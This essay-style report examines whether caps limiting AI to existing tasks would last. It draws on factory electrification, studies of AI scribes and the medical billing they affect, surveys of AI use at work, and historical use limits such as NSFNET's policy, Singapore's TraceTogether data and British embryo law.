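In the 1890s some manufacturers went further and divided their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a shorter shaft. This typically cut their coal use by 20 to 25 per cent. But energy made up only 0.5 to 3 per cent of the cost of a finished product, so even the largest savings lowered that cost by less than 1 per cent. The economic historian Paul David drew attention to this slow start in a 1990 paper, "The Dynamo and the Computer". According to History News Network's account of his argument, an observer in 1900 would have seen little sign that electricity was making business more efficient, although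 New York and London had had generating stations since 1881.

Manufacturers gained far more when they gave each machine its own motor and removed the shafts altogether. They could then arrange machines in the order of the work, and cranes could travel through the space where the belts had been. Factories became cleaner and better lit, and a breakdown stopped only one machine. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised reports from manufacturers whose output had often risen by 20 or 30 per cent with the same floor space, machines and number of workers.

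These reports came from enthusiasts at engineering meetings, so they may be too favourable, but national statistics are consistent with them. Devine shows that output per hour of work in manufacturing grew by 1.3 per cent a year before 1919 and by 3.1 per cent a year afterwards, when individual motors were becoming standard. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, also link the acceleration to a new way of running factories that depended on electric power.

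The whole change took about forty years. Electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the power for driving machinery in 1899, 25 per cent in 1909 and about 78 per cent in 1929. Few owners wanted to scrap equipment that still worked, and toolmakers had to redesign their machines to take a motor. Some older plants kept their line shafts until the 1960s.

A replacement does not always lead to redesign. When steam engines earlier replaced water wheels, manufacturers changed little else. Devine explains that they wanted power at a lower cost, or in places and seasons where a river could not supply it, and the engine turned the same shafts as the wheel. Motors were different because they could be small and go anywhere in the building. An AI model is more like the motor in this respect, since the bank can use it for a single step at almost any point in its work.

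The effect of a cap on electric motors would have depended heavily on its wording. A cap that allowed motors to do any work factories already did would have permitted one on every loom, because the looms still wove cloth. A cap that allowed them only to replace the steam engine in turning the main shaft would have prevented most of the gain.

### Where the gains lie

Economists call electricity a general-purpose technology, a term from Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg's 1995 work. Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2000) also apply it to computers in *Beyond Computation*. They argue that such technologies are valuable mostly because they make further innovations possible, including new ways to organise work.

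In one of their examples, the medical supplier Baxter built an electronic ordering system for hospitals, called ASAP, simply to replace the orders its sales representatives wrote out by hand. Each handwritten order cost an estimated $25 to $35, and a large hospital could generate 50,000 a year. Once the system gave Baxter data on each hospital's stock, the company began to manage the stock as well, designing storerooms and replenishing supplies automatically. Later versions let hospitals order from other suppliers. ASAP saved $10 million to $15 million a year, but Baxter's managers believed they gained even more from extra sales to the 5,500 hospitals that had installed it.

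A cap that limited ASAP to order-taking would have preserved the saving and given up the rest. It is less clear whether the cap would have applied to stock management, which was existing work for hospital staff, who had always looked after their own storerooms, but new to Baxter.

Brynjolfsson and Hitt also looked for this pattern in data on more than 600 firms between 1987 and 1994. The measured benefits of computers were about equal to their costs over a single year, and the benefits were two to eight times as large over longer periods. They suggest that the one-year figure reflects the direct effect of the computers, while the longer-term figure includes what firms gained by reorganising around them. This is an inference, because the productivity data don't record what each firm changed, but it fits their other finding that firms gained more from computers when they also let individual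 employees and teams make more decisions.

The economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb apply similar reasoning to AI in their book *Power and Prediction* (2022). They distinguish a point solution, which improves one step of a process and leaves the rest unchanged, from a system solution, which changes other steps too. At the imaginary bank, drafting replies is a point solution. A system solution might let customers dispute a £5 fee on their phones and refund it at once. Nobody would then write a letter or spend nine minutes checking the answer, and the task on the permitted list would largely disappear.

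Replacement is therefore often only the first stage of adoption. A firm can start there because it has to change only one part of its work, and it may find only later that the larger gains depend on changing the other parts. If so, a substitution-only cap is easiest to keep in the early years, when it rules out little that anyone wants to do. Support for the cap then would be a poor guide to how long it could last. This history is also a reason for caution about results from the first few months after AI takes over existing tasks in a workplace.

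### When early habits set

Habit can keep people using a new technology the way they used the old one, even when they would gain by changing. Brynjolfsson and Hitt describe a medical manufacturer, which they call MacroMed, that bought computer-controlled machines to make a greater variety of products. Its workers kept their old practices. One explained that the key to productivity was to avoid stopping a machine to change products. That had been good advice for the old equipment, but it defeated the purpose of the new machines. They were flexible enough that the workers could run them almost exactly like the old ones.

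Nobody at MacroMed was trying to resist the change. The managers eventually installed the equipment at a new site, with young employees who knew little about the old methods. Productivity rose so much that the managers ordered the windows painted black to stop competitors from looking in.

Tyre and Orlikowski (1994), in *Windows of Opportunity*, found a similar tendency in three manufacturing and service organisations. People explored and modified a new technology for only a short period after its introduction, then settled into routines that often had unsolved problems built into them. Their version for managers, *Exploiting Opportunities for Technological Improvement in Organizations* (MIT Sloan Management Review), adds that the effort dropped sharply after the first few months but could return in later bursts, when users turned to old problems or met new challenges.

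This is the best evidence for an informal limit. If the bank's clerks use the model only for letters during the first six months, they may well continue to do so. A strict rule for those months might even have much of the same effect as a permanent one.

But routines form around whatever people happen to be doing, and people experiment most in the first months. A clerk who starts using the model for mortgage customers in the second month may make a habit of that too. The habits of one organisation also do not bind its competitors. Many of the factories that made full use of electric motors were new buildings, whose owners had no shafts to keep. Old firms can go on using a new technology only as a replacement for the old one for decades, while newer firms change the industry around them.

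Wanda Orlikowski's own later research also makes the early window look less dependable. AcaWiki's *Improvising organizational transformation over time* summarises her 1996 study of a firm that kept adapting its work after introducing a new computer system. At any given time, many of the new practices were ones nobody had anticipated in the period before. She thought the details were probably specific to that firm, but that similar continuing adaptation was likely elsewhere.

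These studies predate AI tools that their makers update every few months. Tyre and Orlikowski found that a new challenge starts another burst of experiment. An update that adds a useful ability might do the same, so frequent updates could keep routines from becoming fixed. MacroMed is a reason to doubt this, because its workers had far more capable machines and went on working as before. A clerk whose screen looks the same after an update may not notice that the model can do more.

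People nevertheless seem more likely to keep experimenting with a general-purpose model than with factory equipment. MacroMed's workers had to stop a machine to use its flexibility, and they believed that stopping it hurt productivity. A clerk can try a new use for the model by typing a sentence, and loses perhaps a minute if the result is useless.

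## What happened when AI was brought in for tasks people already did?

Some AI products leave their users much less room to experiment than the bank's model does. An AI scribe listens to a conversation between a doctor and a patient and drafts a note for the patient's record, and the doctor corrects and signs it. Doctors have always written such notes, and some hospitals employ people to write them, so a substitution-only cap would clearly allow the software. Large American hospital groups began giving AI scribes to their doctors in 2023, mainly to reduce typing and exhaustion, and researchers have since measured what else changed.

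### Time saved and patients seen

*Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,809 clinicians who received an AI scribe with 6,772 who did not, at five American academic health systems. For every eight hours of scheduled appointments, the scribe cut time spent on notes by 16.0 minutes, or about 10 per cent, but cut total time in the electronic record by only 13.4 minutes. Rotenstein and colleagues suggest that clinicians put some of the saved time into other work in the record, such as answering patients' messages. Work outside scheduled hours did not change significantly.

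Clinicians who received the software also saw 0.49 more patients a week, a rise of 1.7 per cent, although none of the health systems required it. This is an increase in volume, but only of about one visit a fortnight. The effect is small partly because many clinicians hardly used the software. Only about a third are known to have used it for at least half of their visits, and that group saw one more patient a week. The effect could still grow, because the estimates are most reliable for the first five months, and factory owners took far longer than that to work out how to use electric motors.

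Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity*, looked at money as well as time. They studied 1.2 million visits to 1,565 physicians at the University of California, San Francisco, 698 of whom started using an AI scribe. Those physicians had 0.80 more visits a week than the comparison group and billed 1.81 more relative value units, which American health systems use to measure and charge for a doctor's work. Insurers did not refuse a larger share of their claims than before.

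At UCSF, the estimated increases were 2.8 per cent for visits and 5.8 per cent for billing units, which implies that the average visit brought in about 3 per cent more. Roughly half of the extra billing therefore came from seeing more patients and half from charging more for each visit. In both studies, most physicians chose whether to use a scribe, and those who did may have differed from the rest in ways the researchers couldn't measure. The studies also overlap, since 552 of the 1,809 recipients in the larger one came from UCSF.

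*AI Adoption and Productivity in Healthcare* (Aslim, Hoffmann and Yin, 2026) found a much larger effect in a network of six hospitals. The network gave physicians access to a scribe at different times, without telling them exactly when they would get it. After a physician gained access, monthly billing rose by about 35 units, or 21 per cent, and visits rose by five or six a month. The rise in visits was less than twice UCSF's, but the percentage rise in billing was more than three times as large, so the two places differ mostly in how much more physicians charged per visit.

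Dollar estimates vary as widely. Rotenstein and colleagues calculated an extra $167 a month for each clinician at the rates paid by Medicare, the American public insurance scheme for older people. The UCSF figures come to about $254. The Peterson Health Technology Institute reported $1,004 a month at one health system, according to Bruce (2026) in *AI scribes, billing tools drive up healthcare costs*.

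None of these academic studies reports funding from a scribe company, but some have ties to one. A gift from Ken and Kathy Hao to monitor AI in clinical care helped pay for the UCSF study and the five-system study. A Wisconsin health endowment and a federal agency also helped fund the five-system study. One of the five systems, Mass General Brigham, had invested in Abridge, which makes one of the scribes. Aslim and colleagues studied Abridge's product using data from its platform and thank the company for administrative support.

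### From a fuller note to a larger bill

American doctors bill each office visit at one of several levels, based on how complex the decisions were or how long the visit took. In an example from Aslim and colleagues, a short, simple visit earns 1.30 units and a long, complex one earns 2.80. Doctors' bonuses usually depend on their total units.

Suppose a patient mentions a sore knee, high blood pressure and poor sleep. A hurried doctor may treat all three but write up only the knee, so the note supports only a low billing level. An AI scribe records the whole conversation, so the same visit can justify a higher charge. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025), in *Policy brief*, cite a study at Texas Oncology in which diagnoses recorded per visit rose from 3.0 to 4.1 with AI scribes.

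Scribe companies have noticed the commercial value of this. Dai and colleagues point out that Ambience Healthcare would once have promoted its product mainly as a way to save doctors time, as its competitors did, but in July 2025 promoted it as something that "drives revenue-cycle performance". Basic transcription has become so cheap that one company gives it away to doctors, so competitors try to stand out by what their software does with the transcript. Hospitals already employ specialists to choose billing codes, so an AI scribe could take over that work even if AI were limited to existing tasks.

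Insurers have responded. In October 2025, Cigna began automatically lowering many claims at the two highest billing levels by one level unless the documentation clearly supported the charge. The UCSF data end in April 2025, so they can't show how insurers treated scribe-written claims after that. An insurer can also pay less for a claim without refusing it.

Dai and colleagues expect these responses to erode the early gains. Once insurers lower their rates to account for fuller notes, a small clinic without an AI scribe would be paid less for the same visits. That would be a second-order effect on an organisation that never bought the software. This is still a prediction, but it requires very little to come true. Doctors already wrote notes and insurers already reviewed claims, so hospitals and insurers can escalate against each other without giving AI a new kind of task.

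### The insurers' 942 million dollars

National billing data show a clear rise in charges, but not how much of it AI scribes caused. *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination*, an analysis by the health data company Trilliant Health, covers six large health systems that had publicly adopted AI scribes. Between 2018 and 2024, the share of new patients' visits that they billed at the top two levels rose by 12 to 20 percentage points, including a rise from 60.5 to 80.0 per cent in one system. For returning patients, the share rose by 7 to 12 points.

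Much of this probably has other causes. AI scribes became common only towards the end of those six years, and in 2021 new rules changed how doctors choose a billing level. Trilliant Health had no comparison group of systems without scribes. Its earlier work found a similar trend in physicians' offices generally, where the share of returning patients' visits billed at the second-highest level rose from 38.5 per cent in 2018 to 45.0 per cent in 2023.

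The largest figure in the dispute comes from the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, a federation of American health insurers. It estimated that more complex coding cost its members an extra $942 million between 2023 and 2025, and it linked the increase to AI tools (LaPointe, 2026, *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*). About 70 per cent of this sum came from secondary diagnoses, which are conditions that a hospital records in addition to the main reason for a patient's stay, such as anaemia after bowel surgery (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add*). Most of the sum therefore has little to do with note-taking, because software can detect such a condition from a single laboratory result without listening to a conversation.

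The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association had studied maternity wards earlier in 2026. HealthLeaders reports that at the hospitals where coding grew fastest, the share of maternity admissions with a diagnosis of anaemia after birth rose from 4.0 per cent in spring 2022 to 12.3 per cent in early 2025. Transfusions did not increase significantly at the hospitals with the biggest jumps, according to Digital Health Insights, which describes the link to AI as unproven. Mild anaemia seldom requires a transfusion, however. The association's *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* estimates the cost of this one code at $22 million.

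Hospitals reject the accusation. The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) attributes higher charges to older and sicker patients, changes in the coding rules, and the movement of simple cases out of hospitals. It cites a standard measure of how ill hospital patients are, which rose by about 5 per cent between 2019 and 2024. A gradual rise of that size can't easily explain why one diagnosis tripled in under three years, although the insurers' analysts had selected the hospitals with the fastest growth.

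Both sides have money at stake, since Blue Cross insurers pay the hospitals' bills. The American Hospital Association also accuses insurers of exaggerating how sick their private Medicare members are, because the government pays these plans more for sicker members. It cites an estimate by Congress's Medicare advisers that coding illnesses this way contributed to $40 billion in overpayments.

### Better records or inflated ones

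LaPointe reports that companies selling medical coding tools say they are correcting years of incomplete records. Dai and colleagues agree that busy clinicians often leave out long-standing conditions or understate how hard a decision was. If so, bills may be higher because they are now accurate. They may also be higher because doctors are doing more for each patient, or because the software makes ordinary visits look complicated. Holmgren and colleagues say their data cannot distinguish these explanations. Aslim and colleagues assert that the higher charges reflect care that physicians actually gave, but they do not test this. They argue only that a fuller note would have this result.

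Comparing diagnoses with treatments, as the insurers did for anaemia, can show whether care changed, but it can't distinguish an exaggerated diagnosis from an honest record of a mild condition that needed no treatment.

Hospitals could instead assign scribes at random, which would show whether the scribe causes the higher bills. American veterans' hospitals did this with human scribes. *Effect of a National VHA Medical Scribe Pilot on Provider Productivity* (2023) reports more visits and more billing units for each full-time post in cardiology and orthopaedics, but no change in the number of patients each doctor saw per day. A scribe of any kind can therefore lead to more billing, and AI makes scribes cheap enough to give to every doctor. But random assignment alone would not show whether the higher charges were correct.

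The recordings allow a more direct test. Dai and colleagues propose random audits that compare the audio with the signed note. A hospital could go further and ask independent coders to set the billing level from the audio alone, for visits with and without a scribe. If the coders' levels matched the bills for visits with a scribe but exceeded the bills for visits without one, the notes written without a scribe had recorded too little. If the scribe-assisted bills were higher than the coders' levels, the software was inflating them. Combining this test with random assignment would separate all three explanations. The hospital would have to act quickly, because the network that Aslim and colleagues studied keeps its recordings for only 30 days.

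A cap that allows AI only to substitute for existing work has a problem even if AI makes doctors' notes more complete rather than exaggerated. If doctors' notes were incomplete for decades, insurers based their fees and premiums on those incomplete notes. Complete notes then raise costs as surely as exaggerated ones until someone renegotiates the fees. The people who wrote the cap might have regarded note-taking as an isolated clerical task, but much of the American medical payment system depended on the notes being incomplete.

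### Work that nobody would have done

Programmers can give a general-purpose model almost any task, whereas an AI scribe's users can add little to its job beyond what they say aloud in a consultation. In August 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers. They estimated that nobody would otherwise have done 27 per cent of the work they did with Claude (Anthropic, 2025). Since they used Claude in 59 per cent of their work, this would be about 16 per cent of everything they did.

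The figure is approximate. Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, the questionnaire, asked what share of a person's current work with Claude "wouldn't have happened otherwise", which it defined as work no one would have done. Respondents chose one of five bands, from 0–20 per cent to 80–100 per cent, so any average depends on the number used for each band. Using midpoints, for example, would count someone who thought none of the work was new as 10 per cent.

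The respondents were also unusual in that they work for the company that sells Claude, and they gave their names. About half answered a general invitation, and the rest were the 31 per cent of people messaged directly who replied, so enthusiasts may have been more likely to take part. Even a candid engineer would have to guess what would have happened without Claude. The survey is good evidence that AI led to noticeable extra work at Anthropic, but it doesn't reliably show how much.

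It also doesn't measure only new activities. Staff mentioned writing tests and documentation, which programmers have always done, though often reluctantly. In Anthropic's usage records, 8.6 per cent of tasks in Claude Code, its programming tool, were small repairs of the kind that people usually put off. These are volume effects, and a substitution-only cap would allow all of them. The general pattern in the survey is also a volume effect, since people said they spent slightly less time on most kinds of task but produced considerably more.

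Other uses were closer to new activities. One engineer who normally worked on the parts of a program that users don't see built a complex user interface, and said it would have been impossible without Claude. A researcher ran many copies of Claude at once to try different approaches to the same problem. The team that helps train new versions of Claude used it mostly to run extra experiments, and these could affect the pace of AI research as well as one company's workload.

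### Taking on colleagues' tasks

At another technology company, an American firm with about 200 employees, people did more of each other's work. Ranganathan and Ye studied the company for eight months, observing people at work two days a week, following internal messages and holding more than 40 interviews (*AI Doesn’t Reduce Work—It Intensifies It*, American Association for Physician Leadership, 2026). The company paid for AI tools but did not require anyone to use them.

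Product managers and designers began to write code, and researchers took on engineering tasks. Engineers then had to review, correct and finish their colleagues' work, often after an informal request for help. People also started small tasks during lunch or just before leaving their desks, because typing a request to the model hardly felt like work. Several said they were as busy as before, or busier.

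The firm already employed programmers, so a cap based on its existing tasks would have permitted everything the designers did, even though programming was new to them. Limiting the coding tools to engineers would have prevented the designers from taking up programming, but it would not have stopped the engineers from working through lunch.

The study covers one firm in an industry that likes new software, and Ranganathan and Ye had no similar firm without AI to compare it with. They describe the research as still in progress and give no figures for how much extra work people did. However, they could see people change their habits, while Anthropic's survey relied on what respondents remembered or wished to report. The finding about extra reviewing is especially useful because the work fell on engineers who had not asked for it, and a survey of the designers might have missed it.

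### More code, but not as many more programs

Larger studies have counted what programmers produce. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), by He and colleagues (not those who simulated energy use), covers 802 developers at a firm that had ordered its staff to double their output with AI. The number of code changes each developer proposed did double, and the share that colleagues later reversed did not rise. This shows that programmers can produce twice as much with AI when their employer insists, but not that they would have chosen to.

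According to an MIT Sloan article of September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, and that downloads did not rise to match. If both increases applied to the same programmers, each release would involve more than twice as much coding activity as before.

So AI can greatly increase the output of a task but have a much smaller effect on what reaches the public. Programmers still have to decide what to build, check that it works and persuade someone to use it, and AI had not sped up those steps as much. The bank's letters showed the same pattern when drafting was only a quarter of the cost. A regulator who counted lines of code would therefore see a much larger effect than one who counted downloads. The extra code may still matter to the people who maintain it.

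These figures also don't distinguish more of the same work from new kinds of work, because a code change looks much the same whether it repairs an old program or starts one that nobody would have written before. Anthropic's survey suggests that both occur. Researchers would have to examine what the changes were for to tell how much of each there is.

### New tasks in Danish workplaces

Technology companies are likely to show larger effects than most employers. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) studied a much broader group in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*. In late 2023 and 2024, they surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations that seemed especially open to AI, including teaching, accounting and journalism. They linked the answers to official records of pay and hours.

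AI chatbots had spread widely, yet Humlum and Vestergaard found no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours in any of the occupations they studied, and could rule out average changes of more than about 1 per cent. Users saved about 3 per cent of their working time. At least in payroll records, these second-order effects are much smaller than the software studies suggest. But people can take on different tasks without working longer or earning more, so the records do not prove that the work itself stayed the same.

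Chatbots had created new tasks for 8.4 per cent of the workers surveyed. Many of these tasks came from using the tools, such as checking what a chatbot had written. The share may well be higher now, because the surveys predate the AI agents of 2025 and 2026, which can carry out long tasks by themselves.

Some workers with new tasks did not use chatbots at all. Teachers, for instance, had begun checking whether pupils had written their own homework. Limiting school staff to approved uses of AI would not have prevented this extra work, because the pupils were using AI at home.

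## Outside AI, which limits on use have held and which gave way?

None of these studies tested a formal limit on what people could use AI for, so they can't show whether such a limit would last. Governments, churches and regulators have set similar limits on older technologies, some of which lasted for decades and others for months. Useful points of comparison are what each limit allowed, who could see when it was broken, who gained from breaking it, what the penalty was, and who could lawfully change it.

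### When expansion counts as creep

When a limit on use gives way, people usually call it function creep. The Dutch legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops noticed that hundreds of publications a year used the term but nobody had analysed it. *The concept of function creep* (Koops, 2021) defines it as an "imperceptibly transformative" change in what a data-processing system is meant to do, which is open to dispute for that reason. Systems gain new uses all the time, and people often call this innovation. Koops calls it creep when the change turns the system into something different but nobody properly acknowledges this, so the discussion that the change calls for doesn't take place.

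If the directors of the imaginary bank announced that their model would start writing to mortgage customers, and explained why, the limit would give way without creep, though the expansion might be unwise. If a manager instead added one kind of letter a month until the model dealt with everything, that would be creep, even though each addition was small and even if the written limit never changed.

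The researcher Arif Kornweitz argues in *Change as a trace of dominant norms* that the term is misleading, because people build algorithmic systems to be repurposed, and treating each new use as an exception suggests that someone had the system under control in the first place. This is a fair description of a general-purpose model, but it goes too far as a general prediction, because some data systems have stayed limited to a narrow purpose once the law required it.

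Safeguards can also weaken while the purpose stays the same. Naarttijärvi (2022), in *Function creep, altered affordances, and safeguard rollbacks*, describes surveillance powers that began with strict limits, which officials later blamed for making the powers ineffective. At the bank, the equivalent would be to cut the clerks' checking time from nine minutes to two without changing the list of permitted letters.

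### A research network with commercial traffic

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) set up a computer network, NSFNET, in the mid-1980s to connect researchers to its supercomputer centres. The network's long-distance lines, known as the backbone, became the main route for American internet traffic. Regional networks could use the backbone free of charge, but only for research and education. NSF's published policy (1992) allowed companies to announce new products for use in research but not to advertise them, and it prohibited using the network for private business only if that use was "extensive".

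NSF had good reasons to limit commercial use of its network. *Commercialization of the Internet* (Kahin, 1990), a summary of a Harvard workshop, describes concerns that commercial services would overload the network and compete unfairly with private companies, which had to pay for their own lines.

Breaches were very hard to detect. As BTW Media's *the acceptable use policy as an invisible allocation rule* points out, a router can identify a message's destination more easily than the sender's purpose. A parent could email a student about coursework, and probably about anything else too, as long as the family didn't write too often. NSF did not monitor what people sent, and looked into possible breaches only when someone reported them. Three libraries in Idaho had to promise their "best effort" to comply and accept that abuse might lead to disconnection, but there is no known case of anyone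 being disconnected for abuse.

Sorting customers into commercial and academic ones was no easier, because the same database could serve both professors and law firms. The head of a rival network told Congress that Dialog, which sold access to databases, had bought a commercial connection and found that it reached fewer than 5 per cent of internet users. He alleged that Dialog then switched to a connection meant for research and education. But Stephen Wolff, who ran NSF's networking division, held that a company could sell information to researchers over the network.

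Many users also stood to gain from a looser rule. Kahin reports that use of the backbone was growing by 15 to 20 per cent a month or more, and that commercial services regularly asked for access. Wolff (1992), in *Testimony of Dr. Stephen S. Wolff*, told Congress that the ".COM" part of the network was growing fastest and that traffic had increased more than fifty-fold since August 1988. Much of that traffic was presumably research and education, so the limit did little to hold down permitted use.

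The policy gave way in practice before NSF formally abandoned it. Curran (2015), in *AUP revision to allow commercial traffic*, recalls that before 1991, staff asked obviously commercial organisations whether their use directly supported research. Several months after NSF revised the policy that year, its service centre learned that it could assume such use qualified. Companies no longer had to show this themselves, although the rule still restricted use to research and education. This quiet reversal fits Koops's definition better than anything Congress did later. Grudin (2015), in *AUP revision to allow commercial traffic*, remembers hearing in 1993 that commercial traffic had begun because enforcement was lax. Both men were writing more than twenty years after the events.

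By March 1992, NSF's lawyers believed that its acceptable use policy was already as liberal as the law allowed. Congress changed the law that October, letting NSF support networks with other substantial uses if those uses tended to make the networks better for research and education. Almost any paying customer could meet this condition by helping to cover the cost of faster lines. Wolff (1993) wrote in an email, *what has NSF done to follow congressional AUP mandate?*, that NSF had "all but done away with" the policy. NSF (1995) announced that it had shut down the backbone on 30 April because researchers could now buy the same service from companies.

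This was only partly a failure. In a 1989 plan that Kahin quotes, the federal government already expected industry to take over from it. The limit also kept some commercial traffic off the backbone for several years. But companies built their own networks to carry that traffic, so the limit did not contain the commercial internet, which grew up alongside the research network.

### Singapore's contact-tracing data

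Singapore's government made a much simpler promise about TraceTogether, which it launched in 2020 to help officials find people who might have caught Covid-19. A phone app or small token recorded which other users had been nearby. *TraceTogether and police investigations* (Giam, 2021), a speech by an opposition member of parliament, quotes the original privacy statement, under which the health ministry would use the data "solely" for contact tracing. The foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, repeated the assurance at a press conference in June 2020.

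The promise did not bind the police, because the government had not exempted the data from Singapore's Criminal Procedure Code, which gives police the power to obtain evidence. The police requested TraceTogether data to investigate a murder committed in May 2020. Balakrishnan, who was also in charge of the government's digital programme, later said he had forgotten about the Code when he gave his assurances, according to another opposition speech, published by the Workers' Party (2021).

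Users had no way to detect the request. The news site Mothership (2021) reports that Balakrishnan began an internal review about a month before a member of parliament submitted a question on the subject in early December. The public found out on 4 January 2021, when the government answered the question. Giam notes that the privacy statement changed the same afternoon. Four days later, the Smart Nation and Digital Government Office's *Upcoming Legislative Provisions For Usage Of Data From Digital Contact Tracing Solutions* (2021) acknowledged the government's error.

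Parliament replaced the promise with a law in February. Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI, explains in *Amendments In Covid-19 (Temporary Measures) Act* (2021) that police could use the data only for seven categories of serious offence, such as kidnapping, rape and causing death. Any official who misused it faced a fine of up to 20,000 Singapore dollars, up to two years in prison, or both. These restrictions overrode all other laws, and the government had to delete the data once the pandemic was over. The law formalised the powers that had caused the controversy, as Bloomberg's *Singapore Passes Law to Use Covid Tracing for Criminal Probes* (2021) reports, but it also narrowed them, because the Code had not limited the police to seven kinds of crime.

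The narrower limit seems to have held. It was a short list of crimes, with a prison sentence for going beyond it, and it did better than a minister's promise. The home affairs ministry's *Written Reply to Parliamentary Question on Use of TraceTogether Data* (2022) states that the police had requested the data only once, for the 2020 murder. According to MDDI's *Discontinuation of TraceTogether and SafeEntry* (2024), the government had deleted all the personal data by 1 February 2024 except what related to that case. This evidence comes from the government that the law was meant to restrain, and the police may simply have found the data less useful than phone records or security cameras. Still, more than 80 per cent of the population had the app or a token, so the data must have been tempting.

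### Number-plate cameras

Many American towns bought number-plate cameras to find stolen cars and solve local crimes. Flock Safety, which supplies many of them, lets police forces search one another's cameras, so an officer in Texas can look for a car in Illinois. In May 2025 the news site 404 Media reported, based on search records from the police in Danville, Illinois, that officers around the country had made more than 4,000 searches on behalf of federal agencies or for reasons that suggested immigration enforcement.

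Since 2024, Illinois law has prohibited the state's police from sharing number-plate data for immigration enforcement. In August 2025, the Illinois Secretary of State announced that Flock had given US Customs and Border Protection access to data from the state. Flock said it was pausing its trials with federal agencies.

The breaches came to light because officers have to enter a reason for each search, and some had typed "immigration". An officer who typed "investigation" would have revealed nothing. Requiring a written reason is better than what NSFNET had, but it relies on the honesty of the person the limit is supposed to restrain, and others usually read the reason only after the search.

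The people who made the searches also risked little. An officer in another state did not answer to Illinois, and a town that objected could do little except stop sharing its data or cancel its contract. In early 2026 the police in Mountain View, California, switched off their cameras after finding that outside agencies had already searched the city's data without permission.

A list of permitted tasks would not have helped. Finding a car by its number plate is the same task whether the driver is a suspected thief or someone immigration officers want to deport. Towns were trying to limit the purpose of a search, which the software can't detect.

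### Tasers in place of guns

British police introduced Tasers under a rule that was much like a substitution-only cap. When five forces in England and Wales began a trial in 2003, only firearms officers could carry the electric-shock weapons, and only at incidents where they were already authorised to use guns. The Taser was meant to give them an alternative to shooting someone.

The limit was clear, and senior officers could check it because they knew who carried a Taser and required a report after each use. It still lasted only four years. In 2007 the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, let firearms officers use Tasers at other violent incidents and began a trial with officers who did not carry guns. In late 2008 it extended that arrangement to all forces. Tasers had been a substitute for guns, but were now also a substitute for batons, pepper spray and talking. Ministers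 announced these changes openly, so this was not function creep in Koops's sense.

In a trial published in 2019, the criminologist Barak Ariel and colleagues tested how this wider use affected policing. They randomly assigned City of London Police shifts to include officers with Tasers or not. Officers carrying a Taser used force 48 per cent more often than officers on shifts without Tasers, and colleagues without one on the same shifts as Taser carriers used force 19 per cent more often.

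The officers hardly ever fired the Tasers, so most of the extra force took other forms, such as handcuffing or restraining someone. Ariel and colleagues suggest that seeing a weapon makes people more aggressive, which leads officers to use force. Assaults on officers also rose, from three to six, but these numbers are too small to mean much. The City of London is a small financial district with its own police, so the size of the effect may well differ elsewhere.

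The trial suggests that regulators enforcing a cap on AI could miss wider effects if they measured only what the AI does. A regulator who looked only at how often officers fired their Tasers would have concluded that very little had changed.

### Two British limits on embryos

Since 1990, British law has limited research on human embryos to the first 14 days of development. A committee led by the philosopher Mary Warnock proposed this limit in 1984. At about 14 days, a line of cells called the primitive streak appears, marking where the body will form. After that, an embryo can no longer split into twins. The law requires researchers to stop when the streak appears or after 14 days, whichever comes first. The committee knew that development does not change suddenly on the fourteenth day, but it wanted a limit that everyone could check by counting days.

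Enforcement is also simple. A laboratory needs a licence for each project from the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which can inspect its records, and a researcher who breaks the rule can go to prison for up to ten years. Few scientists would gain from a breach, and most of that gain would come from publishing the results, which would expose the breach.

The 14-day limit on growing human embryos in the laboratory was barely tested for its first 26 years, because no laboratory could keep them alive for much longer than a week. In 2016, teams in Britain and the United States kept embryos alive for 12 or 13 days and then stopped because of the limit. Scientists have since pressed for more time. The International Society for Stem Cell Research dropped its absolute ban on going past 14 days in 2021, and in November 2024 Britain's fertility regulator, the HFEA, proposed extending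 the limit to 28 days. But that change would need an Act of Parliament, and the 14-day limit was still in force when the HFEA made its proposal.

Meanwhile, biologists have found another way to study this stage of development. They can grow stem cells into structures that resemble an embryo of about 14 days, without an egg or sperm. The 1990 Act did not cover these models because nobody had made one at the time. The limit on embryos has held, but it no longer determines what people can study. There is now a separate problem of deciding how closely a model has to resemble an embryo before the same rule should apply.

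Britain controls mitochondrial donation even more tightly. Mitochondria supply cells with energy and carry a few genes of their own, which children inherit from their mothers. Faults in these genes can cause fatal diseases. To prevent these diseases, doctors move the parents' main genetic material into a donor's egg that has healthy mitochondria. Parliament allowed the treatment in 2015, but only to avoid serious mitochondrial disease. A clinic needs a licence to offer it, and the HFEA must also approve its use for each patient.

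The only licensed clinic, in Newcastle, reported in July 2025 that eight children had been born after the treatment. By 2017, a clinic in Kyiv was already using a similar technique to treat infertility, a larger market because it affects far more couples than mitochondrial disease does. A British clinic could not gradually expand into infertility treatment in this way, because the HFEA reviews every case before treatment starts. Case-by-case review is practical for a few dozen patients, but supervising the bank's model this way would take 10,000 approvals a month.

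### A telephone at the end of the lane

Old Order Amish churches in Pennsylvania restricted the telephone without banning it. Diane Zimmerman Umble tells the history in *Holding the Line* (1996). Around 1910, churches in Lancaster County decided that members should not have telephones in their homes, because they might encourage gossip and lead people to visit each other less. By the 1930s, some families wanted a way to call a doctor. The churches came to accept shared telephones in small outdoor huts, often at the end of a farm lane.

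The Amish limited where a telephone could be, which neighbours could easily check, rather than which calls were acceptable. The location also discouraged long conversations, because the caller had to walk there, stand in the cold and perhaps leave the line free for another family. This limited telephone use without anyone having to count calls, whereas a telephone company in the 1900s could only ask its customers not to chat.

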